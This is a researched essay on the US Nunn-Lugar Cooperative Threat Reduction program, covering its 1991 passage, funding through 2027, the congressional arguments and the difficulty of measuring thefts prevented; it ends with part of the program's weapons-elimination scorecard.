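# The Nunn-Lugar Program and the Problem of Measuring an Averted Nuclear Catastrophe

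## What was the Nunn-Lugar program, and what was it meant to prevent?

The Nunn-Lugar program is the US Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction program. Since 1992 it has paid to destroy, move and guard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in other countries, beginning with the states that emerged from the Soviet Union. Its common name comes from Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who sponsored the law that established it. President George H. W. Bush signed that law on December 12, 1991, about two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Energy and State Departments later built related programs, which together with Nunn-Lugar are called the threat reduction programs.

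The law set two objectives, according to the National Academy of Sciences report *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). The first was to help transport, store, safeguard and destroy the weapons, and the second was to help prevent proliferation, the spread of weapons to states or groups that did not have them. The program is difficult to judge mainly because inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile but cannot observe a theft that never happened.

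### What the Soviet Union left behind

A short inventory by Harold Johnson, in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, gives the scale of the problem. Johnson presented it to a Senate subcommittee in March 2000 on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditors of Congress. By the estimates Johnson cited, the Soviet Union in 1991 had about:

- 30,000 nuclear weapons;
- 650 tonnes of weapons-usable material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, from which a bomb can be made;
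- 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons;
- 2,500 delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry the weapons.

It also employed hundreds of thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians who knew how to design and build such weapons. The numbers are round because nobody outside had an exact count. The figure for material deserves the most attention because a bomb takes only kilograms of it, so a loss far too small to alter the total could still be enough for a weapon.

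The nuclear weapons were in four of the new states. Most were in Russia, but the National Academy of Sciences estimates that about 4,000 were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in December 1991. By Senator Lugar's count, these weapons made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers. All four states were in political and economic crisis, and their soldiers, guards and physicists depended on governments that were short of money.

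### The dangers, and the work against each

"Loose nukes" covered at least five dangers that called for quite different work, though the program's defenders often spoke of them as one.

| Danger | What the United States paid for | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or sale of a complete weapon | Secure transport and storage of warheads | Defense |
| Theft of weapons-usable material | Security upgrades: locks, sensors, guards and inventory systems | Energy |
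| New nuclear states | Destruction of missiles, silos and bombers outside Russia | Defense |
| Weapons experts working for other countries | Civilian research projects for scientists | State and Energy, with some Defense money |
| Accident with a weapon or its material | Safer transport and storage | Defense |

An army can number and guard each warhead, but uranium and plutonium are harder to track because they come as metal, powder and fuel in many containers. A plant without a proper inventory may not notice if some goes missing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), experts warned Congress in 1996 about deteriorating security and a lack of accounting procedures at Russian nuclear and chemical facilities. The Department of Energy had started its own program to secure nuclear material in 1995, after some early work funded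 by the Defense Department.

Apart from theft, the worry was that newly independent states would keep the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol with Russia and the United States in May 1992, making commitments meant to bring the Soviet nuclear weapons together in Russia. Carrying out those commitments required money, and Johnson noted that Ukraine and Kazakhstan had little capacity of their own to destroy the missiles and launchers on their soil.

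The State Department helped set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union and Japan sponsored. The center funded peaceful work by underpaid weapons scientists. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program tried to draw unemployed weapons scientists into commercial projects.

The Defense Department also helped Russia destroy its own missiles, silos and submarines, a large part of the work that fits none of the five rows. Russia was already a nuclear state and remained one, and silos were not at risk of theft. The case for this spending was that it removed weapons that had threatened the United States and helped Russia meet its obligations under arms control treaties. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, called the program "defense by other means". During the 1990s the program also expanded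 to cover the Soviet chemical stockpile and what remained of a secret biological weapons program.

At first all of the money was in the Defense Department's budget, and the other departments lent their experts. From fiscal year 1997, which began in October 1996, each department paid for and managed the projects that relied on its expertise. The State Department also negotiated the agreements that a country had to sign before any work could start.

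### How the money worked

Recipient governments got goods and services, not cash. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which has run Nunn-Lugar for the Defense Department since 1998, signs contracts with companies that supply the cranes, fences or cutting crews. This makes the aid hard to divert to other uses and the deliveries possible to count. It also meant that outsiders had to enter some of the most secret sites in Russia, which Russian officials often resisted. A 1992 "umbrella agreement" between the United States and Russia supplied the legal framework, including rules on who would be liable if something went wrong.

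Russia was supposed to pay part of the cost, but often could not. In 1996 the Defense Department told Congress that it would pay no more than half, about $275 million, for a Russian facility to store components from dismantled warheads. Two years later Russia announced that it could not pay its share. By 2000, Johnson reported, the estimated American cost of the building had passed $640 million, and packaging the plutonium to be stored there could add another $650 million.

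Congress first authorized $400 million for fiscal 1992. By 2000 the total for the Departments of Defense, Energy and State had passed $4.7 billion. Defense accounted for 68 percent of that total: 28 percent for delivery vehicles, 22 percent for the safety and security of nuclear weapons, and 18 percent for everything else. Energy accounted for 27 percent, more than half of it for securing weapons-usable material, and State for 5 percent.

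Annual spending then rose for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service puts it at about $1.65 billion in 2013 across all agencies, $1.59 billion in 2014 and $1.25 billion in 2015. It gives the combined request for 2016 as $1.4 billion in one place and $1.67 billion in another, so the totals are rough. The Energy Department's main program for securing material received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014, more than all the threat reduction programs together had cost up to 2000.

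### From the former Soviet Union to the present

Congress was slow to let the program work outside the former Soviet Union. The House blocked Senator Lugar's first attempt, in the defense bill for 2003. A year later Congress allowed $50 million for short projects there, and in 2004 the George W. Bush administration used that authority to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. In the defense act for 2008, Congress stopped limiting this work to short emergency projects. By 2013, according to the Obama administration, the Defense Department was funding roughly as much work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. The later work included helping to destroy Syria's chemical weapons outside Syria.

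Most of the work in Russia ended between 2013 and 2014, and Nunn-Lugar funding fell with it, from $581.5 million in 2014 to $365.1 million in 2015, according to DTRA's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). Funding then held fairly steady for some years. Congress appropriated $360 million for 2021, as Arms Control Today reported in *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*, and $351.6 million for 2023, according to OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account*.

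Funding has fallen since then. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book* gives $296.1 million for 2025. Congress provided $282.8 million for 2026 in a law the president signed on February 3, 2026, according to OMB (2026), the White House budget office. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* (the Defense Department has used that name since 2025) requests $221.3 million for 2027, a further cut of 22 percent. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real decline is steeper.

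The program's spending has also shifted toward biological threats. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, a draft of the 2026 defense bill, divided the program's $282.8 million as the administration had requested, with $160.4 million for reducing biological threats, $30.6 million for nuclear security, and $6.3 million for delivery vehicles. In the 1990s, delivery vehicles had taken about two fifths of the Defense Department's threat reduction money. Much of the biological work involves improving practices in laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and supporting systems that detect disease outbreaks. Biological work already made up nearly 60 percent of the request for 2016.

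DTRA's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) sums up the program's current approach as "Eliminate, Secure, Detect and Interdict". The agency says it is still reshaping the program to fit the administration's review of foreign assistance and its wish that allies pay more.

The related programs have diverged. The Department of Energy (2025) still works to reduce and, where possible, eliminate weapons-usable material around the world, partly by converting or closing research reactors. Its whole nonproliferation account, which covers more than threat reduction, is about $2.4 billion both for 2026 and in the request for 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). A flat total can still include cuts within the account, and some members of Congress raised proposed cuts to the account and its staff in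 hearings on the 2027 request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

The Energy and Defense Departments still do some work together. In August 2026, NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, announced that it and DTRA had removed a cobalt-60 source from a facility in Guatemala. Cobalt-60 is a radioactive metal that cannot produce a nuclear explosion but could contaminate a city district. The State Department's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction has moved furthest from the program's original purpose in 1991. Its *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026), a notice inviting grant applications, describes the office's task as stopping the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting American intellectual property and technologies with both civilian and military uses, including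 AI and biotechnology.

### How to judge an event that does not happen

Evaluators use a few terms for programs like these, which a door lock can illustrate. Suppose a family fits a stronger lock in January, and by December nobody has broken in. The new lock is the *output*, which is what the effort directly produced. The *outcome* is the change the family wanted, a lower chance of burglary. The *counterfactual* is the same year in the same house with the old lock, which nobody can observe. *Additionality* is the part of the result that would not have occurred without the new lock. If no burglar came near the house, the lock prevented nothing that year. If the landlord was about to fit the same lock anyway, the family's money added almost nothing. To the family, both cases look the same as one in which a burglar tried the door and gave up.

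An insurance company can estimate how many burglaries a lock prevents by comparing thousands of houses with and without it. The Soviet Union collapsed only once, so there is no collapse without American help to compare it with. The remaining option is something like timing a locksmith's attempt to break through the door. That time is a *proxy measure*, an indirect measure used when the objective itself can't be measured, whereas a count of burglaries would be a direct measure.

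The threat reduction programs vary greatly in how well their output indicates their effect on security. A missile in Ukraine was itself the threat, so destroying it removed that threat, though Ukraine might have destroyed it without help. Johnson found effects easiest to demonstrate in this kind of work, where both governments had agreed on the goal, the threat was a tangible object and officials on the two sides worked well together. Output is a weaker indicator for storage sites. The National Academy of Sciences warned that a count of completed facilities may not show whether the stocks inside are secure, and Nunn-Lugar officials admitted to GAO that they could not measure how much their improvements to transport and storage had increased safety in Russia. Johnson thought it impossible to determine how the programs affected physicists' inclination to sell weapons skills abroad.

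Even a direct measure, such as a count of known thefts, can mislead, because a plant that keeps poor records may lose material without its managers finding out. An inventory system that worked as intended might therefore increase the count.

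## How was Congress persuaded without evidence of thefts prevented?

On November 25, 1991, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the president spend defense money on destroying Soviet weapons. No senator who spoke for the measure pointed to a stolen warhead or a missing kilogram of uranium. No one could show that American help would stop a theft either, because no such program had ever run. Twelve days earlier, a larger plan with much the same purpose had collapsed under opposition from both parties. Later writers have cited that turnaround as evidence that well-timed research can sway Congress.

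### The plan that failed

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried and failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. Soon afterwards Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, went from a conference in Budapest to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that Washington had to help the Soviet leadership keep control of its nuclear weapons, according to participants' accounts gathered in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid.

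In early November, while House and Senate negotiators were reconciling their versions of the 1992 defense bill, the two chairmen merged their ideas and wrote them into it. The package covered food, medicine, and the transport, storage and dismantling of weapons. It also covered converting arms factories to civilian work, cleaning up military sites, and training and housing discharged missile officers.

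Nunn pulled the aid plan from the Pentagon's bill on November 13. Conservative Republicans had started the opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times article *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* (1991), but Nunn's own party gave him little help. Democratic leaders had been accusing President Bush of ignoring needs at home, and Harris Wofford had just won an upset in a Pennsylvania Senate election on that theme. Nunn and Aspin pleaded with Bush for a statement of support, but the administration only repeated that it had "no objection". Nunn said he would try again early in 1992, though he feared that election-year politics would kill the idea. He also conceded that the administration could probably send some food and do limited work on weapons without a new law.

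### Twelve days in November

Soviet officials had begun asking for help before the plan failed. Around October 24, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons. Other visitors came to Washington until mid-November, including Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev and two civilian defense analysts, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin.

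On November 19 David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, brought three scholars to meet Nunn and Senator Lugar, an Indiana Republican. One was Ashton Carter, who directed a research center at Harvard and had just finished a six-month study of the Soviet arsenal. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), by Carter, Miller and colleagues, described three dangers that Nunn later summarized for the Senate. The weapons might be divided among new states in ways that made them unsafe, somebody might seize, steal, sell or use one, and weapons, parts or knowledge might leak abroad.

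The study analyzed how Moscow controlled its weapons and how revolution, secession or civil disorder could break that control. Observers at the time thought the control was still holding. In December, The Christian Science Monitor's *Handling the 'Nukes' Still Based in Ukraine* described Soviet command of the nuclear forces as seemingly intact. *Reducing the nuclear dangers from the former Soviet Union* lists the same three dangers and describes the system for guarding the weapons as "apparently still intact at present".

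After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast, and the group announced its proposal that day. The Los Angeles Times, in *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* (1991), quoted his estimate that the Soviets could dismantle 2,000 weapons a year on their own. At that rate, the 15,000 they wanted to destroy would take about seven years. The White House still said that it needed no new authority that year.

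The Senate passed the measure on November 25 as an amendment to a bill about a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Hours later it voted 87 to 7 to spend up to $200 million more on flying food and medicine to Soviet cities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* (1991). The House approved the weapons measure by voice vote soon afterwards.

The Senate voted for a ceiling of $500 million, but the law that Bush signed on December 12, after the House had also agreed, allowed $400 million. Some later accounts mistakenly give the Senate's figure. The amendment let the president transfer money that Congress had already given the Defense Department for 1992, but only if a separate appropriations act permitted it. Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, therefore added a clause urging the negotiators on an emergency spending bill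 to grant that permission before Congress went home. Because the money came out of existing accounts, the Pentagon had to give up something else for every dollar it spent on Soviet weapons.

### What the senators argued, and on what evidence

The transcript in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) is a more reliable guide to this debate than memoirs. Carter and his colleague William Perry, writing eight years later, gave the wrong date for the vote and named the wrong bill as the one amended. The transcript records five arguments from supporters, which rested on very different kinds of evidence.

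The most urgent argument was that the chance would not last. Nunn told Byrd that he did not know whether the United States could do in February or March what it could do in the next few weeks. Part of the evidence was that Ukraine would vote on independence in six days. Nunn also quoted a Russian nationalist who had won six million votes in the last presidential election and talked of using military means against Kazakhstan. Senator Joseph Biden read out a five-day-old Soviet Defense Ministry statement complaining that people had stolen military equipment and army property "in certain areas". This was the closest anyone came to giving evidence of theft, and the statement did not mention nuclear weapons.

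The estimates of how long the Soviets would need were no firmer. Biden cited an aide to Gorbachev who had said that dismantling the whole arsenal would take 40 years. For the 27,000 weapons Biden counted, that meant about 675 a year, a third of the rate Carter had given the newspapers four days earlier. At Carter's rate, the work would take between 13 and 14 years. No senator remarked on the difference. Senators also gave different figures for the size of the arsenal, 27,000 weapons in some speeches and 30,000 in others.

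The argument that Moscow had asked for help rested on testimony. Senator Ted Stevens, who had helped host Mikhailov's delegation, called its case very compelling. Lugar said that Soviet officials had pointed to nearly 15,000 weapons they would like to destroy with American help. The Soviet officials had an interest in making this case, since Mikhailov's ministry was in charge of dismantling weapons and stood to receive the aid. *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, in The National Interest, had already dismissed earlier Soviet warnings of nuclear chaos as attempts to exploit Western anxieties "and pocketbooks". Russian officials later insisted that they could dismantle their warheads without American help. Still, the same ministry was secretive and spent much of the 1990s keeping Americans out of its most sensitive sites. It was unusual for such a body to admit that it could not cope, and the senators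 were right to give the admission some weight.

Many speakers insisted that the measure was not foreign aid. Byrd had voted against most foreign aid for years and wanted West Virginia voters to know that he was not changing his mind. Nunn called the amendment self-defense. This claim was about how to classify the spending, so it hardly depended on evidence, but the drafters had written the bill to fit it. The money came from the defense budget and counted against the legal limit on defense spending, and the work was to go to American firms and technicians as far as feasible.

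Supporters also promised savings. Nunn compared the program to an oil change that spares the owner an engine overhaul, and Biden thought it could become the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history. They based this on comparisons with other defense spending. The ceiling of $500 million was about one sixth of one percent of a $291 billion defense budget, and an eighth of the $4 billion that the government was spending that year on missile defense research. These comparisons showed that the program was cheap, but to show that it was worth the money, a senator would have needed some idea of how likely the feared events were and how much the program would reduce that likelihood. Nobody on the floor offered either number, and analysts attempted them only later.

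The last argument drew on secret intelligence. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, spoke of significant warnings about Soviet instability and the spread of weapons, but said he could not discuss classified matters. Most of what he could say in public concerned the hunger expected that winter. Economists expected Soviet output to fall by about 30 percent that year, and the country's production of certain medical items was on course to meet only one percent of its needs. These public details were better evidence of a political collapse than of a nuclear theft. Other senators had to take the classified warnings on trust, and one member of Boren's own committee used intelligence to argue the opposite.

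### The case against

That member was Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, who did most of the arguing for the eight Republicans who voted no. He said he shared the sponsors' goal but doubted that the amendment would achieve it. "Money is fungible," he told the Senate, meaning that every dollar the United States spent on destroying old Soviet weapons freed a dollar for Moscow to spend on something else. He said intelligence reports showed that Moscow was still modernizing its strategic missiles.

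Lugar conceded part of this. He said the Soviet Union had already committed itself to destroying the weapons and might eventually pay for the work without American help, but American money would get it done sooner. He added that the president could pay American contractors to do the work. Nunn responded by predicting that Soviet military production would drop sharply by the spring because the republics were cutting off the money.

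Wallop then went through the conditions. Before any aid could flow, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
- forgoing excessive military modernization and the replacement of destroyed weapons;
- keeping material from destroyed warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States verify the destruction;
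- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights.

Wallop asked what "substantial" meant. Nunn replied that he took it to mean "large" and that the president would decide. When Wallop showed that a clause on replacing destroyed weapons could be read two ways, Nunn rewrote it on the spot. Wallop also asked how anyone would know whether the Soviets were reusing bomb material. Lugar answered that Americans working on the ground would see more than inspectors ever had. Wallop thought it safer for the United States to take ownership of the material and remove it. The United States did this a few years later with 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan.

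Wallop's hardest question was how the president could certify that the Soviet Union was committed to arms control. A presidential report that February had found it in violation of agreements on missile defense and biological weapons. Nunn pointed to the words "committed to", which left the judgment to the president, and suggested that the program might help a new republic get rid of biological weapons it had inherited. Wallop regarded such phrases as "words of convenience" that a government would stretch whenever it wanted to do business.

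Biden took the opposite view from Wallop and would have dropped the conditions altogether. He compared them to refusing to help a man unload the gun he was pointing at your head because the man had broken a promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage. The comparison is a good answer to the demand for good behavior but a weaker one to the point about fungibility, since the man would not save money by having someone else unload his gun.

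### Did a research report change the Senate's mind?

Soskis asked how much credit belongs to the foundations that paid for Carter's work. Carnegie had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington research center, and part of the money supported work on weapons cooperation with Moscow. The W. Alton Jones Foundation made grants in the same field. Carnegie and MacArthur paid for the task force that produced the Harvard study, and Hamburg arranged the meeting where the senators heard about it.

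To support the claim that the Harvard briefing made a difference, Soskis noted that some sources treat the failed Nunn-Aspin plan as a scientific "control". They reason that the briefing must have made the difference because the Senate rejected the idea without it and accepted the idea with it a few days later. But a control should match the treated case in everything except the treatment, and the two attempts differed in many other ways.

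| | Nunn-Aspin plan, withdrawn November 13 | Nunn-Lugar amendment, passed November 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Maximum cost | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Food and medicine | In the plan | In a separate amendment |
| Factory conversion, retraining and housing | In the plan | Left out |
| Route to a vote | The two chairmen inserted it during House-Senate negotiations | A floor amendment with more than 20 cosponsors |
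| White House | "No objection" | No opposition, and support according to press reports |
| Harvard briefing | Not yet held | Held for the sponsors, then for 16 senators |

The parties had also called a truce. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, told the Senate that Bush had taken unfair criticism for helping people overseas and that senators who voted for this money should not attack Bush for spending it. Al Gore, a Democrat, agreed. The truce removed a large obstacle. The plan had failed two weeks earlier largely because each party feared what the other would say about foreign aid in an election year.

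The vote on the airlift comes closer to a controlled comparison. The airlift of food and medicine passed 87 to 7 and the measure to destroy weapons passed 86 to 8, although food and medicine had been one of the least popular parts of the Nunn-Aspin plan. The Harvard study was about nuclear weapons, so if it had been the main cause of the turnaround, support for destroying weapons should have risen well above support for food. Boren had also presented the airlift as a matter of national security, so fear of Soviet collapse may have produced both majorities, and Carter's briefing may have added to that fear. But a briefing about the control of warheads cannot explain most of a change that was just as large for food.

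Soskis wrote that several senators who had voted against the Nunn-Aspin plan changed their votes. But Nunn had withdrawn that plan, and the newspaper report of its defeat mentions no vote on it, so there is no list of opponents to compare with the 86 senators who voted for Nunn-Lugar.

The participants gave different explanations. Nunn and Lugar remembered the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had ever seen and gave Carter's analysis much of the credit. Richard Combs, an aide to Nunn, recalled that the study reinforced what Nunn already believed and that the briefing impressed Lugar. Carter and Perry, who both later ran the program from the Pentagon, wrote that the senators' staffs were already working on a similar scheme when the two men arrived. In 1999 Lugar instead stressed the warnings of Russian leaders. The political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani also gave the Soviet visitors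 much of the credit, arguing that they had turned the subject from charity to national security. Soskis found that unconvincing because American researchers had been making the same point. Mikhailov's October appeal also came before the Nunn-Aspin plan failed, so it cannot by itself explain why the next attempt succeeded.

Soskis left open how far the study shaped the law itself. The amendment's text shows that the study supplied the statement of the problem, but that the remedy was largely in the Nunn-Aspin plan already. The opening findings list three dangers in nearly the same words that Nunn used on the floor to summarize the study. The operative part authorizes help with transporting, storing and destroying weapons, which the weapons part of the Nunn-Aspin plan also covered.

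Soskis thought Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast, and he suggested that the delay might have left nuclear material unsecured. The delay would probably have lasted months, since Nunn had already promised to try again early in 1992, though the election year might have prolonged it. It is doubtful that those months made much difference. The United States and Russia did not sign the agreement that allowed work to start until June 1992, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003), the Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the program's first year. A later law might have delayed the agreement and the spending too, but very little equipment reached the former Soviet Union in the months that the study is supposed to have saved.

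The foundations' share is even harder to isolate, because Carter and his colleagues had university posts and might have done some of the work without grants. Scott Kohler, in a case study that Soskis excerpted, warned that tracing the law directly to the grants "would be a gross oversimplification". The foundations' clearest contribution was paying people to think about the problem for years before senators needed an answer within a week.

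### Keeping the money coming

By 1993 the chaos that senators had feared in 1991 had not arrived, and the program's defenders began to describe it as a long-term effort to reduce threats rather than an emergency measure. From the mid-1990s they spoke more about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Critics could read these changes as a search for new reasons to keep an old program. The chaos might not have arrived because the program had reduced the danger or because the danger had been smaller than people feared, and neither side could prove which explanation was right.

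Congress could at least see how slowly the program spent its money. After three years, the two administrations had committed $434 million of the $1.2 billion available and spent only about a tenth of the total. The authority to use $329 million had expired. Some members suspected that the money was paying for plane tickets and hotel rooms for delegations to Moscow.

The program's scope grew and then shrank. In 1992 Nunn, Lugar and two other senators visited Russia and Ukraine on a trip that Carnegie helped pay for, and afterwards Congress let the program help convert arms factories. By the 1994 budget it could also pay for environmental cleanup and housing for retired officers. Nunn and Lugar had left out much the same items to win the vote in 1991, and from 1996 Congress banned them one after another. Some members asked why the money should house Russian officers when American veterans lacked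 homes. Perry replied that several of the new states had laws against discharging officers who had nowhere to live, so the missile units could not disband until their officers had housing. Congress was not persuaded, and made the bans permanent in the defense bill for 2000.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further in 1996 and called for an end to all the funding. It acknowledged that there had been a real emergency in 1991, when even firm opponents of foreign aid saw the value of helping. But it argued that the urgency had since passed, that the program had achieved very little, and that the money had made it easier for Russia to modernize its forces and fight its war in Chechnya.

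Those last two complaints conflict, because a program that had delivered so little could not have freed much money for a war. By the end of 1994, when the war in Chechnya began, the program had spent about $120 million across four countries. Cato's case would be stronger if Moscow had budgeted around aid it expected to receive, but that claim would need its own evidence.

### How far the fungibility objection reaches

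Members of the House raised this objection in the 1996 debate over the next year's funding. Representative Gerald Solomon said that the United States was paying to dismantle Russia's old missiles while Russia built new ones, and Representative Duncan Hunter asked whether it made sense to subsidize Moscow "to the tune of some $300 million". Donald Rumsfeld expressed a similar concern in January 2001, during his confirmation as Secretary of Defense.

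Defenders usually answered that Russia received equipment and services, never cash. That addressed theft and diversion but not fungibility, because Russia could spend the money it saved on a donated crane on something else. Their better answer was that without the aid, Russia would have left the old weapons where they were and still spent its own money on new ones.

A made-up example shows why this answer matters most. Suppose the United States pays the $100 million it costs to destroy a group of missiles. If Russia would have spent the full $100 million itself, the aid destroys no additional missiles and frees $100 million for Russia. If Russia would have spent $30 million, the aid buys $70 million worth of extra destruction and frees $30 million. If Russia would have spent nothing, the aid buys $100 million worth of extra destruction and frees nothing. The objection is therefore strong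 where the aid adds little destruction, and settling how much it adds largely settles the objection too.

Fungibility was a bigger problem for the missile cuts than for the safe custody of warheads and nuclear material. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably afford the cuts it had promised under the START I treaty, but argued that American help made them faster and safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials did not share Washington's view that safe custody was a priority, so they were unlikely to have spent much of their own money on it.

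Most members of Congress preferred to pay for destroying missiles, although this work was the most open to the objection that Russia was already obliged to do it. In its version of the 1999 budget, the House cut $53.4 million from the destruction of chemical weapons and added $31.4 million for destroying missiles and other strategic arms, because those threatened the United States directly. In the same report, the House committee complained that Russia seemed unwilling to destroy such arms without American help, despite its treaty obligations. The final bill restored the original split.

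Concern about fungibility also led Congress to attach many of its conditions. For 1998 it barred money for destroying weapons under START II, a later treaty, until the Secretary of Defense certified that Russia would share the cost. It withheld money for a second wing of the Russian storage site for bomb material until there was an agreement letting Americans confirm what was inside. It refused to pay for building a plant to destroy chemical weapons in the budgets for 2000 and 2001, but allowed construction money again for 2002.

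Some members also wanted to tie the aid to Russian foreign policy. Supporters replied that Russia would simply turn down the aid, keep its weapons and continue the policies that Congress disliked. Biden had made a similar argument in 1991. Congress left those links out of the 1997 bill. The conditions it did impose held up some of the money for 2003 until Congress authorized the president to waive the certifications. Those conditions mainly concerned Russia's spending, conduct and openness, and none required evidence that theft had become less likely.

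### New evidence in 1996

In June 1996 Nunn and Lugar, joined by Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, asked the Senate for more money and a broader program. This time they had attacks to cite, and in the debate (Congressional Record, 1996) senators repeatedly mentioned the Japanese cult that had released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway the year before. They also cited the bombings of the World Trade Center and of a federal building in Oklahoma City, and the radioactive cesium that Chechen rebels had left in a Moscow park.

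These events were good evidence that some groups wanted to kill large numbers of people and could obtain dangerous materials, but much weaker evidence about Soviet stockpiles. The cult had made its own sarin, and the American bombers had used ordinary chemicals. The cesium had turned up in Russia, but nobody can make a nuclear bomb from cesium, and the rebels had attached no explosives to scatter it.

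Domenici cited more relevant evidence, a new report on nuclear smuggling from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report described a worrying rise in trafficking and predicted that poorly paid nuclear workers would continue to be tempted to steal. Smuggling cases are direct evidence of leakage, but most of the material in the cases known by then was not weapons-grade, and a count of seizures does not measure how much was smuggled undetected.

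The most telling evidence in the debate was about the United States. Nunn described an exercise in which the first hundred or so rescuers rushed into a simulated disaster and referees promptly declared them dead. In another, hospital staff handled contaminated patients so carelessly that within hours most of the staff counted as dead or disabled. Such exercises measure a weakness without waiting for an attack. The senators had no comparable test of a Russian storage site to report, although Lugar called such sites "unsafe and insecure".

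Lugar also warned that Americans could expect nuclear, chemical or biological terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade unless the United States responded to leaking weapons and materials as vigorously as it had fought the Cold War. This prediction was hard to test because, if no attack came, supporters could credit the response and skeptics could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

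Strom Thurmond, the South Carolina Republican who now chaired the Armed Services Committee, backed the plan to train American rescuers but had serious doubts about the rest. Nobody had told the Senate what the new work in Russia would cost in later years, and the Energy Department had not yet spent the money it already had. He asked whether the defense budget should pay for foreign assistance while Russia was building new missiles and passing nuclear technology to Iran and China.

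Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary answered his question about the unspent money directly, writing that her department's progress at Russian sites had "outpaced available funding". She added that prevention cost far less than coping with stolen material. He also asked about future costs but received no figure in reply. Administration officials had testified that the Nunn-Lugar program needed no extra money, yet Perry, now Secretary of Defense, sent a letter of support. Congress still added $94 million, with $37 million for the Defense Department and $57 million for the Energy Department, whose budget for securing nuclear material rose from the $95 million requested to $152 million.

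### The $30 billion proposal

In January 2001, an Energy Department task force made the boldest request. It was led by Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel to Democratic presidents. The Baker-Cutler report called the possible theft and sale of Russian weapons or weapons-usable material the most urgent unmet threat to American security. It proposed spending $30 billion over ten years on the Energy Department's share of the work alone. That is $3 billion a year, about fourteen times the $214 million the department had requested for 2001 to secure material, employ weapons scientists and create civilian work in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

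The new George W. Bush administration, by contrast, cut the Energy Department's planned 2002 request for securing nuclear material from more than $200 million to $138.8 million. After the September 11 attacks, carried out with hijacked airliners, Congress raised the sum to about $179 million and added another $120 million in an emergency bill.

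## How many of the counted weapons would have been destroyed anyway?

The Nunn-Lugar program's managers kept a public count of the weapons it had helped to eliminate. Senator Lugar often quoted this scorecard, and the deactivation of warheads, listed first, became the program's best-known achievement. Soskis gives the number of warheads deactivated as 7,514 in 2009. By June 30, 2012 it was 7,619, according to DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2012). The May 31, 2013 edition, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) calls the final update, lists 7,616.

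All of these numbers are outputs. How much the program added depends on what the four governments would have done with their own money. Auditors were already raising that problem about Russia in 1994.

### What each line counted

DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists each count with a target for 2018. For most lines it also gives a baseline, the amount that existed in the former Soviet Union and Albania around 1994.

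| Line | What one unit is | Around 1994 | Count, May 2013 | Target, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | A warhead taken off its delivery vehicle | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| ICBMs destroyed | A long-range missile based on land | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| ICBM silos eliminated | An underground launcher | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| ICBM mobile launchers destroyed | A vehicle that carries and fires a missile | 442 | 197 | 359 |
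| Bombers eliminated | A long-range aircraft | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | A missile fired from a bomber | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine missile launchers eliminated | A single launch tube | 728 | 492 | 612 |
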